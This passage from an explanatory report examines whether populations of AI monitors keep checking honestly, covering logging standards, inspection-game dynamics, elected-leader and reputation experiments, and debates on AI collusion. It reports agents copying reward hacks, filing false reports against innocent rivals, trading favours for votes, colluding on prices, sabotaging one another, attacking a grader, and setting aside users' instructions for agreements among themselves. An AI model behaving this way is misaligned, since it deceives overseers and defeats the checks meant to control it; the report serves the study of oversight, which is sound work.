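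Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence. As Zhao notes, it also doesn't specify which records would confirm or refute a claim about an agent, or who should write them. Many internal coding agents may not count as high-risk, since that depends on what the system is for. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI work together, because many failures come from unclear delegation or from oversight that nobody carried out.

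Standards might fill some of these gaps. Zhao reports that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026, and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in September. Zhao could not read either standard, so it is unclear whether they require an independent record.

Several drafts have also appeared at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. One that Zhao examined requires audit records to be tamper-evident, but the minimum contents it sets for those records leave out details such as an email's recipient. Another has each participant keep records and makes logging by an independent third party optional. The strictest of the three calls for evidence that reveals omissions and that outsiders can verify without the operator's cooperation.

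These drafts have no legal force, but customers can ask for the same things in their contracts. Zhao advises anyone offered a "tamper-proof" log to ask which record the agent does not write.

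## Whether a population of monitors settles into honest checking

A reliable log lets a principal find out which monitors did their work. Whether most monitors keep doing their work over months depends on which habits spread. Companies copy the agents that score well and retire the rest, and agents pick up methods from one another through shared files. Either process can make careful checking more common or eliminate it.

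### Why checking comes in waves

In the inspection game, neither side gains by changing its behaviour when monitors check 12.5 per cent of tasks and workers break the rule in 2.5 per cent. That calculation doesn't show whether agents would settle at those rates. Replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory, models how the mix of behaviours in a population changes over time. A behaviour that earns more than the alternative becomes more common, and it spreads fastest when its advantage is large and many agents follow each behaviour.

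Let p be the share of workers that break the rule and q the share of monitors that look, and let p′ and q′ be the speeds at which these shares change. Then

p′ = p(1 − p)(g − qdF)

q′ = q(1 − q)(pdB − c)

As before, the worker gains g from a violation and loses F if caught, looking detects a violation with probability d, and the monitor loses c by looking and gains B for a catch. The last bracket in the first equation is a worker's advantage from breaking the rule, and in the second it is a monitor's advantage from looking. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) derives equations of this form and shows that the two shares circle the equilibrium forever without getting closer to it.

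The next table shows one such cycle, starting from a burst of violations and using the earlier values (g = 1, F = 10, d = 0.8, c = 0.1 and B = 5).

| Point in the cycle | Workers that break the rule | Monitors that look | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations peak | 10 per cent | 12.5 per cent | Catches are frequent, so looking spreads |
| Checking peaks | 2.5 per cent | 20 per cent | Violations keep falling and catches become rare |
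| Quietest period | 0.2 per cent | 12.5 per cent | Monitors that skip checks score better |
| Checking is at its lowest | 2.5 per cent | 7 per cent | Workers get away with violations, which spread again |

The quiet period is the dangerous one, because the monitors are already cutting back on checking. Violations are fifty times rarer than at the peak and the monitors have little to report, so a company that looked only at these figures would conclude that it could cut back too.

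Averaged over a whole cycle, the shares equal the equilibrium rates, so a harsher penalty still doesn't reduce the average number of violations. It also makes the swings larger. From the same starting point, raising the penalty from 10 to 100 raises the next peak in violations from 10 per cent to 87 per cent. Violations become so rare under the heavier penalty that nearly all the monitors stop checking, and few are left to respond when violations return.

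### What stops the waves

The equations treat the populations as infinitely large, so a behaviour can become extremely rare and still recover, whereas in a real population it may disappear. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who copied more successful peers, and chance eventually eliminated all but one behaviour in each group. Crime nearly always died out when penalties were very high or barely exceeded the gain from crime. It survived most often at penalties in between.

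This is less reassuring for AI agents than it sounds, because nobody in the simulation can reinvent a behaviour that has vanished, whereas a model update or an unfamiliar task can reintroduce violations at any time. When inspectors were very scarce, the outcome instead depended on whether crime started above or below the rate that makes inspection worthwhile (2.5 per cent in the example above). If it started below that rate, the inspectors gave up before crime had grown, and the population tended to end up entirely criminal. A company that introduces a few monitors while violations are rare, and then copies whichever score best, risks the same outcome.

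The outcome is steadier when inspectors respond directly to violations. In the model of *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the inspector sees the current crime rate and chooses the best response to it, instead of waiting for successful habits to spread. This gives the system a stable equilibrium with some crime and some inspection. A principal can imitate this by measuring the violation rate from random samples and deciding for itself how much checking to do.

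An inspector does better still if it can commit to a random schedule. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a limited number of visits over a longer period, against an opponent who can count them. With that commitment, the opponent obeys the law as long as any visits remain. This limit matters for a monitor with a fixed number of checks each month, because a worker that can count the checks knows when they have run out.

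The principal can fix q. Looking at 13 per cent of tasks is enough to make violations unprofitable, as calculated earlier. According to the equations, violations then die out, but slowly, because complying is better by only 0.04 points. Looking at 25 per cent raises that advantage to 1 point, and the share of workers who commit violations then falls from 10 to 1 per cent 25 times as fast.

Rahman's covert tests can also end the cycle, because planted violations make looking worthwhile even when real ones are rare. With these figures, planted violations alone are enough to do this once they exceed 2.5 per cent of tasks. At 3 per cent, looking spreads to all the monitors and real violations die out. At 1 per cent, the cycle continues, but real violations average 1.5 per cent of tasks instead of 2.5. The calculation assumes that monitors can't tell planted violations from real ones.

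### Who penalises a monitor that doesn't check?

All three deliberate remedies need a principal to keep measuring, inspecting or planting. A group of agents that polices itself faces what economists call the second-order free-rider problem. Suppose 100 monitors protect a shared system. Checking a task reduces a monitor's payoff by 0.1 and prevents harm worth 1 to the group, of which the monitor's share is 0.01. The group gains whenever a monitor checks, but each monitor does better by leaving the checking to others.

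A penalty of more than 0.09 for skipping a check would solve this, but somebody has to find out who skipped. That also takes effort, and the monitor that does it gets only a hundredth of the benefit, as before. Penalising the monitors that fail to penalise others creates the same problem again, because somebody has to check those monitors too.

There are three well-known ways to get monitors to check honestly. Rewarding them for their results on covert tests works as long as the principal keeps running the tests in secret. Elections let the group choose one agent to enforce the rules and replace it later. They work only if voters recognise bad enforcement, want good enforcement, and have a real alternative to vote for. Reputation makes an agent's past conduct affect how much others rely on it, which requires lasting identities and some way to establish who was telling the truth. Researchers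 have tried elections and reputation on groups of language-model agents.

### Elected leaders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), groups of 8 or 20 agents harvested a shared resource, like fish in a lake, that regrows but collapses if they take too much. Each game lasted up to six rounds. In each round, four candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed harvesting policies, and the other agents voted. The winner saw what every agent had taken and reported on it. In half of the games, the instructions allowed agents to lie in public.

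Across 640 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders harvested 55 per cent more in total than groups without leaders, and the resource lasted more than twice as long. They harvested 17 per cent more than groups whose leader was fixed from the start, but the fixed-leader average includes some very bad leaders. In honest games with eight GPT-4o agents, groups with elected leaders harvested 179 units on average, compared with 101 for groups with a fixed competitive leader and 221 for groups with a fixed leader who valued the common good. Elections protected groups from having to keep a bad leader, but appointing the right one worked better. A principal that can identify a good monitor through testing therefore does not need to hold a vote.

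The voters also had an easy choice, because the candidates' personalities were very different, and the competitive ones often got no votes. The leaders could persuade but not punish, so voting for a responsible one didn't expose anybody to a fine. Harvests were significantly less equal with elections than under a fixed leader who valued the common good.

Seyedin and colleagues designed a game in which five agents decide how many of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pool. Every five rounds, the agents elect a manager, who sees all the contributions and can fine or reward each agent. Candidates can send voters private messages. The researchers counted how often these messages offered a deal, such as a reward in return for a vote, with and without a salary of 5 tokens a round for the manager.

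| Model | Deals offered per 100 turns, no salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Making the manager's job valuable led three more models to trade favours for it, but the parties kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace to the end. Voters also failed to hold managers to account. In groups of mixed models, the manager changed in only 4 of 48 elections, because several challengers split the opposition vote. In those four, Grok and Claude were passing the job back and forth.

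The power to punish had a large effect. Grok contributed something in 16 per cent of its turns without a manager or any communication, and in every turn with both. Qwen went from never contributing to contributing in 56 to 76 per cent of turns, but kept breaking its promises about how much it would give. GPT-4o and Grok broke 2.4 and 4.3 per cent of their promises when fines were anonymous, and none when everyone saw who had been fined and why. These differences are small and come from five trials per condition, and the researchers give no estimate of their uncertainty. In Baltaji and Varshney's bribery game, by contrast, openness often made things worse. One plausible reason is that openness there revealed free riders going unpunished, whereas in this study it revealed punishment.

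Voters may also understand their interests and still elect a bad leader. *LLM Economist* (2025) simulated a society of three worker agents that elected one of themselves each year to set taxes. Two of them kept electing each other at the expense of the third, whose welfare stayed about 25 per cent lower. Workers that elected their own monitor could likewise form a majority in favour of leniency.

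### Reputation and false reports

A group can let every agent report the others instead of relying on a leader. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested what happens when some agents are dishonest. The agents competed for 15 rounds as fishing companies, chatbot services or social media marketers. Half were well behaved and half were misaligned, either because the researchers had trained them on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code, or because they were instructed to win at any cost.

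At first, every report led to the removal of the accused agent. Misaligned agents used this to get rid of innocent competitors, even though their training had nothing to do with reporting. In two of the three settings, agents misaligned through training got good agents removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the third, fishing, their reports were mostly accurate. According to the researchers, a company that overfishes hurts everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it.

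Ye and Steinhardt then tried better ways of handling reports. Their score compares how readily each method removes violators with how readily it removes innocent agents. Random removal scores 1. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

| Method | What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The accused agent is removed | 0.74 | 3.14 |
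| Checked | A small model verifies the report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | As above, but a false report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Reputation | Reports count according to the reporter's record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | As above, but each further false report costs more | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Under the simple reputation method, an agent with v valid and f false reports has a reputation of

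(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the small model examines the accused once the score reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent is therefore enough, but if the reporter has a lower reputation, other agents must also report the accused.

A dishonest agent can exploit this formula by mixing true reports with false ones. After 50 of each, its reputation is still 0.50. The escalating version replaces f with k(1 + 2 + … + f), so the second false report counts twice as much as the first, and the third three times as much. With k = 3, the same agent's reputation would be 0.01. The escalating version never had the highest peak, but it came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Removing false reporters outright worked very well against agents that lied constantly, but very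 badly in one setting where honest agents sometimes made mistakes.

Reputation solves only part of the second-order problem. The formulas penalise false reports but not silence, so a monitor that never checks anything keeps its reputation of 2/3 indefinitely. To catch such a monitor, the principal needs cases where it knows a report was due, which covert tests provide. A dishonest monitor that is reset or forked would also start again at 2/3 unless the principal carries its record over. Every method except the naive one relies on a verifying model, and Ye and Steinhardt didn't test attempts to deceive that model.

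### How cheating and warnings spread

Agents also learn from what they see others get away with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could pass that test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. It could instead submit honest code or report the fault. Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time.

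Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A single violation that a monitor misses can therefore lead to many more if other workers see that it was accepted.

Accurate checking did not fully prevent workers from copying cheats. When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 workers that saw a cheat still copied it, even though the cheat was nearly always labelled as rejected. The record had shown them a method that passed the test. Reversing an earlier acceptance after an audit cut the rate of copying from 96 to 68 per cent. These results suggest that a company should remove rejected work from the workers' view instead of just labelling it.

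Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two messages reduced it to 2. But once the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, cheating reached 30 per cent after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent and 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

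The habit was also easier to break than the earlier figures suggest. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had not seen one. The rate fell to 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

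According to Baltaji and Varshney, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (Paglieri et al., 2026) found the same two effects of shared channels. In the swarm it describes, these channels helped cheating spread, but also let agents that did not cheat detect the fraud and organise resistance. In OpenAI's July evaluation, the attack on Hugging Face spread through a shared board within hours, and no comparable resistance formed. Vaid's results suggest this was partly because the agents on that board had been treating cheating as normal for days.

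### Anthropic's swarm experiments

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) studied how groups of Claude agents behave with little structure. Several of its experiments are relevant to whether such agents could check one another.

In one experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that pointed to the right one were scattered among them. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of the other Claude models. The groups failed because agents either kept their decisive fact to themselves or gave way to the apparent consensus. A panel of monitors that discusses a case before voting could fail to raise a correct alarm in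 the same way, so the principal should collect each monitor's evidence and verdict before the discussion starts.

Another experiment tested whether agents notice a lying source. An agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent could have identified the liar by comparing the reports where they overlapped. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. The agents had not been told that a scout might be unreliable, but monitors also have to work without being told which of their sources is lying.

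The agents also tended to act alike. In a programming project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they all defected at the same moment, and everyone's earnings collapsed. Similar behavior would change the waves in the inspection game, because monitors that all respond to a quiet period at once would stop checking together, whereas the equations assume that the change spreads gradually.

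Acting alike can also lead agents to collude. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents that could not communicate directly still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

In one experiment, three agents each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew about the others. With every model, the agents began by assuming that the others were hostile and sabotaged their work. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had won by force. In many successful runs, the agents apologised, cleaned up and asked for a human to step in.

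Cooperation also had benefits. A swarm of 45 agents that reviewed one another's findings, with a separate agent as the final judge, found 266 security flaws in a set of programs. Independent agents assigned to particular parts of the code found 21, using about a quarter as much computing. Within those parts, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same effort, but only 12 flaws were found by both. This suggests running some monitors as a team and others independently.

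Anthropic attributes many of the failures to missing institutions. Its agents had no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to and no colleagues who remembered them. All the agents were Claude models in artificial situations, so mixed groups may behave differently. Still, Anthropic concludes that capable or well-behaved individuals don't automatically make a well-behaved group. This fits Vaid's finding that the same model rarely cheats when alone but cheats constantly among badly behaved agents.

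### Would highly capable systems side with one another?

The experiments involve today's models. People have long disagreed about whether AI systems could still check one another if they became much more capable than humans.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) that people can make collusion among AI systems unlikely by using diverse systems that have separate tasks and share little memory.

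Support for the diversity premise is the most mixed. Models differ in what they are willing to do. In the bribery game, Luna's leaders were lenient with agents that paid them and Haiku's weren't, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused a cheat that Luna nearly always copied. Models differ much less in the mistakes they make. Kohli found that nine judges were worth about two independent votes. A principal can therefore find monitors that won't join a conspiracy more easily than monitors that won't make the same mistakes.

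Giving agents separate tasks helps only if it gives them separate interests. OpenAI's agents in July had separate targets but all had to get past the same scorer, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In Ye and Steinhardt's fishery, competing interests made even misaligned agents report accurately. To apply Drexler's idea, a principal would have to design the rewards so that one system's misconduct leaves another worse off.

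Vaid's fresh agents mostly lost the habit of cheating, which is evidence for limiting shared memory. The July attack is also evidence for this, because agents became more capable by using methods that others had posted on the message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. But Anthropic's sellers coordinated without a private channel, and agents that can't share evidence may miss wrongdoing that none of them can see alone.

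Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think such arrangements would fail. The online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* answers the question *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* by comparing the situation to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths belong to rival factions, and the children reward anyone who informs on a plot. This works only until the sociopaths can take the treasure for themselves.

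The argument starts from the premise that nobody knows how to make highly capable systems want what is good for people. Current evidence can't settle this. Models have protected their peers, accepted favours and attacked a company's servers without orders, but others in similar tests reported faults or refused. Good behaviour in a test is also weak evidence of how a system will behave elsewhere if it recognises the test.

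The next premise is that the systems would gain more from siding with each other than their overseers could offer. Yudkowsky and Soares think the temptation would be strongest when people were about to obtain a superintelligence that shared human values, because the misaligned systems would never get another chance. In the terms of the earlier models, a reward for reporting has to exceed the value of silence, and it gives the monitor no reason to report if the monitor can take the reward anyway. No experiment has tested this, because the agents in these games could not seize the points. The nearest case is again July's attack, in which agents tried to gain control over how they were graded, although many had no honest way to pass.

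The systems would also have to be able to coordinate. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that models can already exchange hidden messages, even when trained separately. Matching prices and cooperation between copies also support this premise, but Seyedin and colleagues' agents broke most of their deals. The trend may matter more than the present level of coordination, since Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce far more often than the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to decide which language to use, and the losers gave up on what their own users had asked for. The settlement was reasonable and hardly conspiratorial, but the agents did put an agreement among themselves above their instructions.

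Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a monitor must be clever enough to understand the tricks of the systems it watches, yet limited enough that nobody has to worry about its loyalty. In Anthropic's tests on liars and scattered evidence, only its strongest model did well on both, which supports the first requirement. But a monitor doesn't need to match a worker's ability when the evidence is easy to check. The model that verified reports for Ye and Steinhardt was about a hundredth the size of the agents it judged, and it improved on the naive method in all 12 combinations. Lean's proof checker is not intelligent at all. The two requirements conflict most for work that only another highly capable system can judge, such as the research on aligning superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

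It is still fair to ask what anyone would do after catching an AI cheating. In July, OpenAI wiped an early message board but kept the impossible tasks, and new agents were using another board within a day. Detecting misconduct helps only if the company then changes what caused it.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose to avoid the question of a monitor's loyalty by using one that has no goals of its own. This "Scientist AI" would only explain what it observes and estimate probabilities. As a guard, it would estimate the chance that another system's proposed action causes harm, and software would block the action if the chance was too high.

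If a monitor without goals is possible, much of the economics of collusion no longer applies, because a worker has nothing to offer it. The group experiments all used ordinary language models, most with instructions to pursue some goal, so they don't test whether anyone can build such a monitor. But they cast doubt on the assumption that it would be impartial. Models rated their own patches too highly when they had nothing to gain, and the analysts who studied the July attack adopted the attackers' point of view without any apparent motive. Such biases may come from imitating human writing, in which case a monitor trained differently might not have them.

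Selection can also make a monitor lenient even if it has no goals. The hypothetical company kept whichever version raised the fewest dismissed alerts, which favours versions that raise few alerts of any kind. The company can get the same result without changing the monitor if it raises the blocking threshold every time an engineer complains about a delay.
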